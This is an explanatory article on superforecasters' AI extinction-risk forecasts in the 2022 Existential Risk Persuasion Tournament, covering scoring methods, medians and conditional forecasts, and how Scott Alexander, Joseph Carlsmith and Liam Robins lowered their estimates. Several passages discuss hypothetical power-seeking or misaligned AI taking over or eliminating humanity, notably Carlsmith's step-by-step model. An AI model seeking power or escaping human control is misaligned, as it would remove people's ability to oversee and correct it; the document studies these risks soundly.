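# Deferring to superforecasters on AI risk: the tournament forecasts, the people who lowered their estimates, and whether they should have

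## What is a superforecaster, and what does deferring to one mean?

A superforecaster is someone whose probabilities for future events have been unusually accurate over many scored predictions. The term comes from a forecasting competition that the US intelligence community funded from 2011 to 2015, in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues looked for the best volunteer forecasters and kept testing them. Most questions were about politics and economics and had an answer within about a year.

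Since 2022 superforecasters have also been part of a dispute over how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to kill most or all people this century. That year the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), where Tetlock is a researcher, asked superforecasters and specialists about this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave 3%. A few people whose own estimates were far higher then lowered them, wholly or partly because of such numbers. Judging whether they should have requires knowing how someone becomes a superforecaster, what the numbers are estimates of, and what it means to adopt someone else's probability.

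### Choosing the forecasters

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) sponsored the competition, which set five research teams against one another. It drew more than 25,000 forecasters and well over a million predictions, according to Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016), in *Superforecasting*. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Its volunteers gave probabilities on matters such as the price of Brent crude oil, clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea, and changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. A superforecaster interviewed by Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, said the organisers chose questions on which a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%.

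Each year the project took the top 2% of its forecasters and put them together in elite teams. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) gives the numbers as sixty people out of 2,800. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, found that the superforecasters as a group did not slide towards the average from one year to the next. Some of the experts the project consulted had predicted that they would, since in a field of thousands some people finish near the top by luck. Individual results varied more. Kokotajlo reports that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from year to year, and that across all forecasters the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was 0.65, which indicates a lot of skill. The group result slightly overstates individual skill, because the superforecasters spent their second year working in teams with one another, and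 teamwork itself improved accuracy.

Forecasters can now also qualify through Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site run by Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project. Good Judgment's *Who are the Superforecasters?* describes a network of nearly 200 professionals, which top performers on the site can qualify to join. GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* lists the requirements as "elite accuracy", good comments and collegiality. The label therefore depends mainly on a scored record, but the company has some discretion.

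### Scoring a forecast

The score here is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes/no question it is $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 70% scores $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$ if the event happens and $(0.7-0)^2 = 0.49$ if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

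IARPA and GJ Open use a version that also adds the squared gap for the "no" answer. This doubles every figure, so the successful 70% forecast scores 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 2. Kokotajlo calculates that on this scale a forecaster who says 80% and is right 80% of the time averages 0.32, about the middle of the tournament's rankings. The best individual in the second year, Doug Lorch, averaged 0.14. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would have to be about 93% sure on every question to match that.

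The square matters because it makes honesty the best policy. If a forecaster believes the probability is $q$ and reports $p$, the score she should expect is

$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

She can do nothing about the second term, and the first is zero only when she reports what she believes.

The same formula barely penalizes underestimates of unlikely disasters such as extinction. Suppose the true probability of some disaster is 3% and a forecaster says 0.38%. Her expected penalty for that error is about 0.0007, compared with the 0.49 penalty for an ordinary 70% forecast that turns out wrong. It would take a very long run of such questions to tell the two forecasts apart, and the AI question won't be resolved before 2100 unless the disaster happens first. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, therefore call ordinary forecasting tournaments "misaligned"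 with the goal of useful forecasts about existential risk. For its distant questions, FRI instead used reciprocal scoring, which means paying participants for predicting what other participants will say.

### Why a median of many forecasts does well

FRI reports a group's median forecast, which is the middle value when the answers are sorted. An invented example shows why the median is usually more accurate than the individual members. Three people forecast three events, all of which then happen.

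| Forecaster | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Average Brier score (0 to 1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50% | 70% | 90% | 0.117 |
| Ben | 70% | 90% | 50% | 0.117 |
| Cleo | 90% | 50% | 70% | 0.117 |
| Median of the three | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.090 |

Each person has one good day and one bad one. The median gives up the good days and escapes the bad ones, and since the score squares the gaps, an escaped bad day is worth more than a lost good one. A median is also hard for one extreme answer to shift. If five people say 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 60%, their mean is 14.2% and their median is 3%. (Whether that is a virtue depends on whether the fifth person knows something.)

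Now suppose that none of the three events happens. The group's median forecast scores 0.49 and its members' scores average 0.517, so the group is almost as wrong as the people in it. Pooling removes the errors peculiar to each forecaster but not the ones they share, so even a panel of eighty gives no protection against a mistaken assumption that all its members start from.

The Good Judgment Project gave more weight to forecasters with good records, then moved the combined forecast closer to 0 or 1. Tetlock and colleagues credit these statistical methods with a 35% improvement over unweighted averaging. By one account in Tetlock's book, Lorch was the only person to beat the combined forecast in the second year, though Kokotajlo could not reconcile this with other figures in the same book. An expert Kokotajlo spoke to thought later data suggested that the gain from moving the forecast closer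 to 0 or 1 was a fluke.

### What an estimate of AI risk is

A personal estimate of AI risk, which people in the field often call "p(doom)", is a degree of belief. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to count, as insurers count car crashes, so the estimate has to come from argument, analogy or someone else's estimate. Published figures vary widely. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with FRI, lists alongside them an estimate of 0.0005% for extinction by 2120 and the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% for existential catastrophe by the same year. Other estimates exceed 50%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger, thinks extinction is the likely result of building superhuman AI with anything like present methods.

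A good part of that spread comes from multiplication. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke the risk by 2070 into steps, each conditional on the ones before:

- it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and act strategically at a high level (65%);
- there are strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%);
- it is much harder to build versions that do not seek power in unintended ways than versions that do but look attractive anyway (40%);
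- some deployed systems do seek power, with damage on the order of a trillion dollars or more (65%).

The product of the first four probabilities is about 14%. His final figure for existential catastrophe was 5%, which implies a probability of a bit under 40% for the fifth step, from serious damage to permanent loss of control. Halving his probability at all five steps lowers the final figure to about 0.16%, and setting each step to 90% raises it to 59%. Two people can therefore disagree moderately about every step and reach final estimates that differ by a factor of several hundred.

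Carlsmith takes an inside view, which means he models how the event would happen and derives its probability from the model. An outside view looks at how similar cases, or similar predictions, have turned out, without modeling the mechanism. Tetlock, drawing on the habits of his best forecasters, advises starting with the outside view and then cautiously adjusting it with the inside view.

For AI, it is hard to say which cases are similar. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together eleven people who thought the risk low, most of them superforecasters, and eleven specialists who thought it high. The two groups started from different histories. The sceptics relied on the fact that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group pointed out that less intelligent species have often died out when a more intelligent one arrived, as large mammals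 did on most continents after humans came. Both are outside views. Yudkowsky, whom Kokotajlo quotes, calls the resulting argument "reference class tennis". Yudkowsky's remedy is to go back to the causal model, but sceptics distrust that kind of reasoning.

### Different questions, different numbers

Some forecasts appear to disagree only because they are about different events. The XPT defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the death of more than 10% of humans within a five-year period, and AI extinction as AI reducing the human population below 5,000. The same superforecasters gave a median probability of 2.13% for catastrophe by 2100, more than five times their median for extinction.

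Existential catastrophe includes more than extinction, and authors define it differently. Ord defines it as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", which would include a permanent tyranny with billions of people alive. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted a definition that was easier to check, so they counted extinction or a collapse in which yearly world output stays under a trillion dollars, or the population under a million, for at least a million years. Takeover by AI is a different event. A reader commenting on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* wondered how the tournament's 2.13% could fit with the 25% that Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters, gave for takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. An AI that seized control but left most people alive would count towards Samotsvety's number but not the tournament's. This difference probably doesn't explain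 the whole gap, but nobody can tell how much it explains without asking both groups the same question.

A forecast's dates and conditions matter as much as its definitions. According to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Someone who agrees with him but expects no such AI before 2150 could still put the risk by 2100 at almost zero. The superforecasters' estimates also vary with dates and conditions. Among those who answered a survey after the tournament, the median for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.225%. When asked to assume that AI able to replace human labour had arrived by 2070, they gave a median for human extinction of 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the two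 camps put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12% and 20%, but their estimates for a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years were 30% and 40%.

The format of the answer can also affect the estimate. In a survey of the general public by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), asking for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. When a reader of FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed this out, an FRI employee replied that the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible, but nobody had yet checked.

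None of this removes the central disagreement, since the superforecasters and specialists in the XPT answered the same question, with the same definition and deadline, and their estimates still differed about eightfold.

### Three things to do with someone else's number

Suppose a person puts the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 20% and learns that the median superforecaster puts it at 0.38%. She might adopt the 0.38%, which makes sense if she thinks the median already reflects everything she knows and her own judgement would add only noise. She might instead move part of the way, perhaps to 10%, treating both figures as imperfect estimates of the same probability. Or she might ask why the superforecasters' figure is so low. She would learn, for instance, that some of the tournament's teams thought an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill the millions of people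 who live in very remote places, and she could then decide whether that is a good argument.

Deference here means changing one's probability because of what others believe, not because of the reasons they give. It includes both adopting their number and moving towards it. Someone who is persuaded by the argument about remote populations has not deferred to anyone, because the argument would be just as good coming from a person with no forecasting record.

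In practice the two overlap. Rosenberg and colleagues found that, for each camp, one of the most informative things a participant could learn was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. They thought this was more likely because participants would take such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence than because they would simply follow their friends. If so, another person's probability is evidence about evidence one has not seen, and ignoring it would be a mistake. But it is easy to count such evidence twice. Our imagined person who lowers their estimate to 10% because of the median, and then lowers it further after reading about the remote populations, may be using the same consideration both times, since it helped produce the median.

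The tournament's own participants did very little deferring. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views over four months of discussion. The people who changed their estimates were mostly outside readers, who had to decide whose judgement to trust when subject experts and proven forecasters disagreed. Tetlock's earlier research gives some reason to trust the forecasters, who tend to be generalists. In his 2005 study of 284 experts and about 29,000 predictions, people who knew many small things forecast better than people who applied one big theory to every new domain. He still thought the theorists were useful, because they do the deep thinking and build the detailed causal models that generalists then weigh against one another. It is much less clear whether that division of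 labour holds for AI, because an AI catastrophe would be without precedent and the generalists' record comes from questions that resolved within a year or so. So the question is whether forecasters without a detailed model of AI may correct the estimates of people who have one.

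## What did the 2022 tournament find about AI?

FRI set up the XPT to have specialists and proven forecasters debate the largest risks to humanity. It ran from June to October 2022 and covered AI, biological threats, nuclear weapons and climate change. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

### Who took part

Tetlock's team advertised online for people who had studied existential risk, "formally or informally", and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. The advertisement, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on participation and accuracy. Two analysts then sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled their disagreements.

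Recruiting this way probably favoured people who already worried about the subject. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's full report, about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts who signed up do not represent their fields, according to the report. Their median comes from specialists who cared enough about human extinction to spend a summer on it, and a random sample of AI researchers might well give a lower one.

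FRI's publications give different counts of the tournament's superforecasters and experts. Hadshar gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while Williams, writing up the forecasts on biological risks, gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Williams must be right, because Hadshar's table of AI forecasts includes 88 superforecasters. Only about 30 of the experts in that table were AI specialists, and the AI figures quoted for "domain experts" come from those specialists.

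### From individual forecasts to mixed teams

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first answered the questions alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated again and submitted new individual forecasts. One more stage followed before the forecasts closed on 31 October. Each team also summarised its members' main arguments for high and low forecasts.

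The tournament had 59 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* counts 172, presumably because it treats each deadline as a separate question. Some deadlines were early enough to test the participants within a few years, and by 2025 FRI knew the answers to 38 of the 172.

Participants had a lot to cover in a few months. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster whose account appears in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, said the organisers assigned each participant at least 15 questions and encouraged them to look at more. Several participants later described the debate as thin. People typically put in dozens of hours, but many gave up. A reader of FRI's announcement noted dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts, which would leave about 72 superforecasters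 and 39 experts at the end. The same reader suspected, though nobody tested it, that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox beliefs, since a forecasting tournament is a much stranger use of time for an academic than for a superforecaster.

### Paying people for forecasts about 2100

Some of the money depended on events that participants would live to see, such as a small pandemic or a limited use of nuclear weapons. That doesn't work for extinction by 2100. The payment would come decades late, and because people could collect it only if humanity survived, a forecast of 0% would always pay best.

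For dates after 2030, FRI therefore used reciprocal scoring. Each forecaster gave her own probability and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Her score depended on how close those predictions came to the groups' actual medians. For AI extinction by 2100, the medians were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. A forecaster who predicted 0.5% and 4% would score well, even if her own estimate was 10%, because her own estimate did not affect her score.

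Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting what other people will say. If those people are careful, this is meant to make the forecasters think carefully about the question too, because working out the right answer is a decent way to predict a group that is trying to find it. The method fails when a forecaster has noticed something that everyone else has missed, because she scores best by predicting that they will keep missing it. Its results are therefore only as good a guide to the truth as the group's beliefs.

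Astral Codex Ten says that past experiments have validated the method. Hadshar claims only that reciprocal accuracy is correlated with accuracy on short-range questions, and says it is unclear whether this holds for long-range ones.

FRI also gave prizes for good written reasons, to encourage participants to explain themselves to people who disagreed. But no payment depended on the accuracy of a person's extinction forecast. The tournament relied on people with good forecasting records or relevant knowledge to give their honest opinion on that question. Astral Codex Ten treats this as acceptable, and it is hard to see what else FRI could have done.

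### The AI forecasts

These are the median forecasts for AI catastrophe and AI extinction.

| Event | Group | Number of forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

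The ratio between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates is largest for the nearest date. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2030 at one in a million, and the experts put it at one in 5,000, which is 200 times as high. The experts' estimate is about 37 times as high for 2050 and about 8 times as high for 2100. More than 90% of the superforecasters' 0.38% risk by 2100 falls after 2050, compared with a little under two thirds of the experts' 3%.

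The groups disagreed much less about whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction. Dividing the extinction forecast for 2100 by the catastrophe forecast gives 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. These are ratios of medians, so they only roughly describe any one person's view. Most of the disagreement about extinction this century therefore comes from the forecasts for catastrophe. An argument that AI could hunt down the last survivors would close little of the gap, because both groups already gave extinction a substantial chance if a catastrophe happened.

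The superforecasters also gave lower estimates than the experts for other risks. They put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1%, against 6% for the experts as a whole, and the chance of a catastrophe at 9%, against 20%. Participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war too. Some of the disagreement about AI may therefore come from a general difference in how likely people think disasters are, which arguments about AI wouldn't resolve.

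Superforecasters still ranked AI near the top of the dangers they considered. They thought a nuclear catastrophe was nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe (4% against 2.13%), but they thought AI was more likely to cause extinction (0.38%) than nuclear war (0.074%) or engineered pathogens (0.01%).

### Do the best predictors of others deserve more weight?

Participants with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of the risk. Among the top fifth, the 16 superforecasters gave a median of 0.088% for human extinction from AI by 2100, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. The five AI experts in the top fifth gave 0.24%, which is also below the overall superforecaster median. FRI suggests that these participants' forecasts deserve extra weight if reciprocal accuracy goes along with accuracy in general.

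There are reasons to be careful about this besides the fact that one of the groups is only five people. The superforecasters were no better than the experts at predicting what experts would say. Their whole advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small community that has spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Another possible explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do. Someone whose view is close to the median will then predict the median well without knowing anything special about AI, while someone whose view is far above it will guess too high. High scores and low risk estimates would then go together whatever the true risk is.

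Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk. This error is some evidence about their judgement in general, but much weaker evidence that they misjudged AI.

### How little the groups converged

The two groups failed to persuade each other, even though FRI paid for persuasion. Karger and colleagues say this would be puzzling if the participants were ideal Bayesian reasoners, who revise their probabilities exactly as the evidence requires, because such people should move closer together as they share what they know. They find it less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely on questions about a future so distant that they would never be proved wrong. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme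 forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

That pattern has another explanation, though. Someone who thinks the danger comes from systems far more capable than those of 2022 should make fairly ordinary forecasts for the next few years and extreme ones for the century, so the pattern doesn't show whether that person is reasoning well.

The report found surprisingly high agreement between the participants most and least concerned about AI on 45 shorter-run indicators. Experts and superforecasters also differed little or not at all on three questions about AI test scores in 2030. If both sides expect much the same few years, most of what happens in those years will be about as likely on one view as on the other, so it will do little to show which group was right.

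They also agreed, more or less, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was coming. AGI usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, and since that is hard to check, the tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a prominent writer on superintelligence, would affirm that it existed. A second write-up by Hadshar gives the superforecasters' medians as 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. The AI experts gave 9%, 46% and 87%, but there were only five of them. (Between 27 and 32 superforecasters answered.)

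Disagreement over whether AGI will arrive this century explains very little of the gap in the extinction forecasts. If extinction by AI requires AGI first, dividing each group's extinction forecast by its chance of AGI raises the experts' figure from 3% to about 3.4% and the superforecasters' from 0.38% to about 0.5%, so the experts' figure is still nearly seven times higher. Timing within the century could matter more, since an AGI built in 2045 would have longer to do damage before 2100 than one built in 2090.

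It is less clear what the superforecasters meant by AGI. After the tournament, FRI asked them about cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or that changes the economy as much as that would. Their median forecast for this by 2070 was 13%, lower than the 20.5% they had given for Bostrom affirming AGI by 2050. Many of them apparently expected something that Bostrom would call AGI but that would leave most people's jobs in place, so their 74.8% is a weaker concession than it looks.

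### Extinction if AGI arrives by 2070

The tournament had no conditional questions about AI extinction. Between November 2022 and February 2023, FRI asked them in an unpaid survey, which 78 of the superforecasters answered. The first row below shows the respondents' forecasts from the tournament.

| Median probability of extinction | Superforecasters (78) | AI experts (21 to 23) |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2100, no condition | 0.225% | 2% |
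| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| By 2100, if world output has grown over 15% in a year by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| By 2200, if world output has grown over 15% in a year by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

Among the superforecasters who answered the survey, the median forecast for 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, a factor of about 4.4, when they assumed AGI by 2070. Hadshar uses this comparison and says that the forecast more than quadrupled. The full report, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, gives a rise from 0.38% to 1%, a factor of about 2.6, because it starts from the median of all the superforecasters in the tournament. Hadshar's comparison is better because it compares the same people's forecasts.

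Even the superforecasters' 1% conditional figure may overstate the risk from AI. The survey asked for the probability of "human extinction" if AGI had arisen, without saying that AI had to be the cause. In the tournament, superforecasters had also put extinction from all causes at 1%. Anyone who read the survey question literally would have included nuclear war and pandemics, which would explain some of the apparent increase.

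With that caveat, the table shows that if AGI comes by 2070, the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk triples when the deadline moves from 2100 to 2200, while the experts' barely changes. Both groups therefore see a real chance of extinction eventually, but the superforecasters expect it to take longer. The two groups' estimates differ by a factor of about nine without the AGI condition, and by a little over two with the condition and a deadline of 2200.

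Someone who is confident that AI able to replace human labour will exist well before 2070, and who trusts superforecasters only about what happens afterwards, should therefore use their estimate of 1% by 2100, or 3% by 2200, instead of the 0.38%.

### Where they would spend the money

Before and after the tournament, FRI asked participants how they would divide three resources among the risks: an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on catastrophic risks. Two groups answering three questions in two surveys produced twelve rankings, and AI came first in eleven. The exception was the superforecasters' answer to the $50 billion question after the tournament, when they put nuclear weapons first and AI second.

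FRI's suggested explanation is that participants thought AI was underfunded at the margin, meaning that the next dollar or researcher would do more good there than elsewhere, even if another risk deserved more in total. That fits the exception, because only the $50 billion question asks about a total. It also means that the superforecasters did not think AI risk was a poor use of money despite giving it a low probability, so anyone who cites their 0.38% as a reason to move funding away from AI disagrees with them.

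### Reviews and publication

FRI released its working paper, which ran to more than 750 pages, in 2023. The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, released two of the paper in 2024, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* on 29 July and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* on 1 August. *Deep Analysis*, an unverified comparison that The Unjournal had the language model Claude write, lists the main criticisms. According to it, the evaluators questioned the definition of an expert and the wording of the questions. They worried that people who saw earlier published forecasts might have anchored on them, and asked whether the analysis had adequately accounted for bias from dropout. They also criticised the lack of training, although the recruitment advertisement had promised a training module.

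One of their objections to the statistics was that the confidence intervals did not properly capture the uncertainty. FRI had put an interval around each median. As one commenter on its announcement explained, such an interval concerns what the median person in the group would forecast and leaves out each forecaster's own uncertainty. A narrow interval around 0.38% means that another set of similar superforecasters would probably give a similar median, not that the true risk is probably close to 0.38%.

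The *International Journal of Forecasting* published a much shorter version by Karger, Rosenberg and three co-authors in 2025. According to The Unjournal's machine comparison of the versions, some changes may reflect its evaluators' comments, but the authors did not add the further statistical tests the evaluators wanted. In the journal abstract, they acknowledge "limits on what even skilled forecasters can achieve in anticipating rare or unprecedented events".

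## Who lowered their estimates because of these numbers, and by how much?

Three people appear to have said publicly that they lowered their estimates of AI risk because of superforecasters' numbers. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, said so in July 2023, when FRI published the tournament's results. Carlsmith said so the same year, after a group of superforecasters reviewed his report. The blogger Liam Robins said so in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (2025), and changed his mind about how much to lower his estimate in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026).

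| Person | Estimate without the superforecasters | Estimate with them | What the superforecasters had said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander, 2023 | 33% | 20 to 25% | 0.38% (extinction by 2100) |
| Carlsmith, 2023 | 5% in his original report | "somewhat" lower, no figure | 1% (existential catastrophe by 2070) |
| Robins, 2025 | 13.8% | 2.76% | 0.12% (existential catastrophe by 2100) |
| Robins, 2026 | 42.2% | 17.4% | 0.88% (AI catastrophe by 2050) |

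The table leaves out people whose estimates fell but who didn't say superforecasters were the reason. For example, the concerned group's median fell in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, but its members had spent the study hearing the sceptics' arguments, so they may not have been deferring.

### Alexander

Alexander had earlier put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33%. Before deciding whether to move towards the tournament's much lower figures, he considered how the tournament might have gone wrong.

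One was bad incentives. Alexander thought these explained little, partly because most of the prize money depended on things other than extinction, and partly because survival until 2100 would hardly distinguish a forecast of 3% from one of 0.4%, so nobody had much to gain by shading their answer. (By the same reasoning, nobody had much to gain by getting it right. His argument makes deliberate bias unlikely but does nothing to rule out carelessness.)

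He also didn't think the forecasters were foolish, because both groups had used history sensibly where it was a guide. Past centuries suggest roughly a 20% chance of another enormous natural plague by 2100. The experts said 8% and the superforecasters 4%, and Alexander thought both answers reasonable given how much medicine has improved. The groups also agreed about global warming. They disagreed only about things that had never happened, such as a global nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI catastrophe. This shows that the participants were competent, but not which group was right about AI, because they had no history of AI catastrophes to use.

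Alexander considered whether the forecasts might be out of date, since the tournament closed a month before ChatGPT came out. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the estimate for an AI catastrophe had risen from 6% to 15% in about a year. The same proportional increase would have taken the superforecasters from about 2% to about 5%. He doubted they would go even that far, because the news since 2022 was mostly that AGI might come sooner, and most of them had already expected it by 2100. FRI also checked with a few participants in May 2023, and they mostly stood by their forecasts.

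Alexander gave more weight to the possibility that the participants were out of their depth. McCluskey, the superforecaster who wrote about taking part, had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Many of the superforecasters he met suspected that recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before, and one thought it a great mystery how an AI could ever understand cause and effect. Alexander wasn't impressed by these objections. But another participant told him afterwards that most of the people he had seen worrying about AI had only a surface understanding of machine learning.

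This left Alexander with what he considered a real disagreement, and he asked what it would mean for him to be obliged to change his mind. He described two theories. On the "Inside View" theory, you take into account everything relevant, including the fact that the experts disagree with you, and if the chance still seems like 33% to you, then 33% is your probability. On the "Outside View" theory, you think about people who believe that the moon landing was fake or that COVID vaccines don't work. You wish they would trust the experts over their own reasoning, so it seems hypocritical not to do the same when you are the one who disagrees with experts.

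Alexander saw two possible compromises. One is to think hard about the outside view and see whether your own sense of the probability shifts. The other is to act on the outside view but still report your inside estimate, so that other people don't count the same opinions twice. He seems to have taken the first route. He ended at 20 to 25%, which he said was the lowest figure he could intuitively accept.

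He didn't go lower because of McCluskey's account. He was tempted to lower his estimate further when he imagined unnamed experts applying their expertise, but the arguments McCluskey reported were ones he had already heard many times and dismissed. He also joked that by keeping his estimate where it was, he was following the example of the superforecasters and experts, who had refused to move towards each other.

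Alexander's update was almost pure deference, because he lowered his estimate even though he thought the forecasters' reasons were bad. In percentage points, he closed between a quarter and two fifths of the gap between his old estimate and the superforecasters' median, and his new estimate was still more than fifty times that median. It was also well above the 5 to 10% that he thought the tournament could justify even after allowing for recent events.

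It is hard to say whether he has revised it since. In *My AI Opinions*, published in June 2026, Alexander (2026) considered the first AIs that humans would have no plausible chance of stopping. He put the chance that these AIs will want to eliminate humanity at 20%, given the companies' current safety efforts. If they don't, he saw a further 30% chance that something else permanently curtails humanity's potential, such as a regime with abhorrent values or an engineered plague on the way to superintelligence. Reading the 30% as conditional, the total is $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.44$, or 44%. The 20% matches the bottom of his 2023 range, but it has no deadline and assumes that such AIs arrive, so it isn't directly comparable with that range.

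He did not mention superforecasters in support of either figure. He still defers to outside opinion about dates. His median for AI that can do 90% of knowledge work jobs is 2034, and in *My AI Opinions* he says he prefers Eli Lifland's later estimates to those of Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo partly "for cowardly Outside View reasons".

### Carlsmith

Carlsmith's case differs because the superforecasters were responding to his own argument. Good Judgment had a group of them review his report and give a probability for each step. They found the early steps likelier than he did and the later ones much less likely. Overall, they put the probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 1%, compared with 5% in his original report. When he published the results in 2023, he wrote that he had updated towards their estimates somewhat, but not heavily. He didn't give his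 own estimate from just before the reviews or after them.

He gave three reasons for not moving further. The written arguments in the reviews hadn't changed his mind much. He was unsure how far to defer to the superforecasters' numbers when he didn't find their arguments persuasive, especially on long-range questions, where they have less of a track record. And he already knew that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he did, so his 5% partly reflected that.

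Carlsmith explained in a footnote why he had to move at all. If higher numbers from the superforecasters would have raised his estimate, then lower numbers had to reduce it. How much depends on how surprising the low numbers were. Suppose, to invent some figures, that he had started at 5%, had been 80% sure that the superforecasters would come in below him, and would have gone up to 9% if they hadn't. His estimate before seeing the result has to equal the average of the estimates he might hold afterwards, so the low result should take him to 4%, since

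$$0.8 \times 4\% + 0.2 \times 9\% = 5\%.$$

An expected result can therefore justify only a small change in an estimate. Carlsmith thought he would probably have predicted the low numbers, but he hadn't written down a prediction.

He also questioned his own habit of judging the forecasters by their written arguments. Everyone in the debate knows roughly the same considerations, and much of the disagreement is about how much weight each one deserves. If good forecasters are better than other people mainly at weighing these considerations, their written arguments will show little of the skill behind their forecasts. This is also a serious problem for Alexander, who stopped lowering his estimate where he did because the arguments he heard were poor.

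Carlsmith was especially unwilling to defer on whether permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe. The superforecasters gave this a 40% chance, while he had given it 95%. He considered it largely a question of ethics, for which a good forecasting record is no particular qualification.

Superforecasters were only part of the outside evidence that made him more sceptical of his own view. He also mentioned academic economists, who seem to think explosive growth from AI is much less likely than he does, and financial markets, whose prices seem to imply the same. So even if he had published a new estimate, we couldn't attribute the whole change to the superforecasters.

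Carlsmith summarized the evidence as showing that superforecasters generally reach lower numbers than his "even after engaging in some depth with the arguments". One XPT participant objected that their group had hardly argued at all. The objection applies more to the tournament than to the Good Judgment reviews, which required reviewers to respond in writing to a long report.

### Robins

Robins made his deference explicit enough to calculate. In June 2025 he took a list of eleven claims from Liron Shapira, who hosts debates about AI risk and thinks that doom is about 50% likely. Anyone who rejects the case for doom has to accept at least one of the claims, such as that AGI isn't coming soon or that humans could stop a misaligned AI in time. Robins gave each a probability, and the result was a 30.63% chance of doom. He then multiplied this by three discounts:

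- 0.75, because people have often predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong;
- 0.2, because superforecasters think the risk is tiny;
- 0.6, because AI developers and senior officials behave as though they think the risk is manageable.

This gave 2.76% by 2040, compared with 13.8% without the superforecasters. In a later version, which fits the same discounts, he started from 37.5% and ended at 3.38%. Robins reasoned that if his estimate was far from the superforecasters', he was probably the one who was wrong.

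The 0.12% he relied on, from the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, was a poor choice. He took the study to show that nearly all superforecasters are sceptics, but a commenter pointed out that the researchers had deliberately recruited sceptical forecasters, so their median doesn't show what a typical superforecaster believes. The tournament's 0.38% would have been better. It might not have changed his result, though, because he used the 0.12% only to justify dividing by five and never put it into the calculation.

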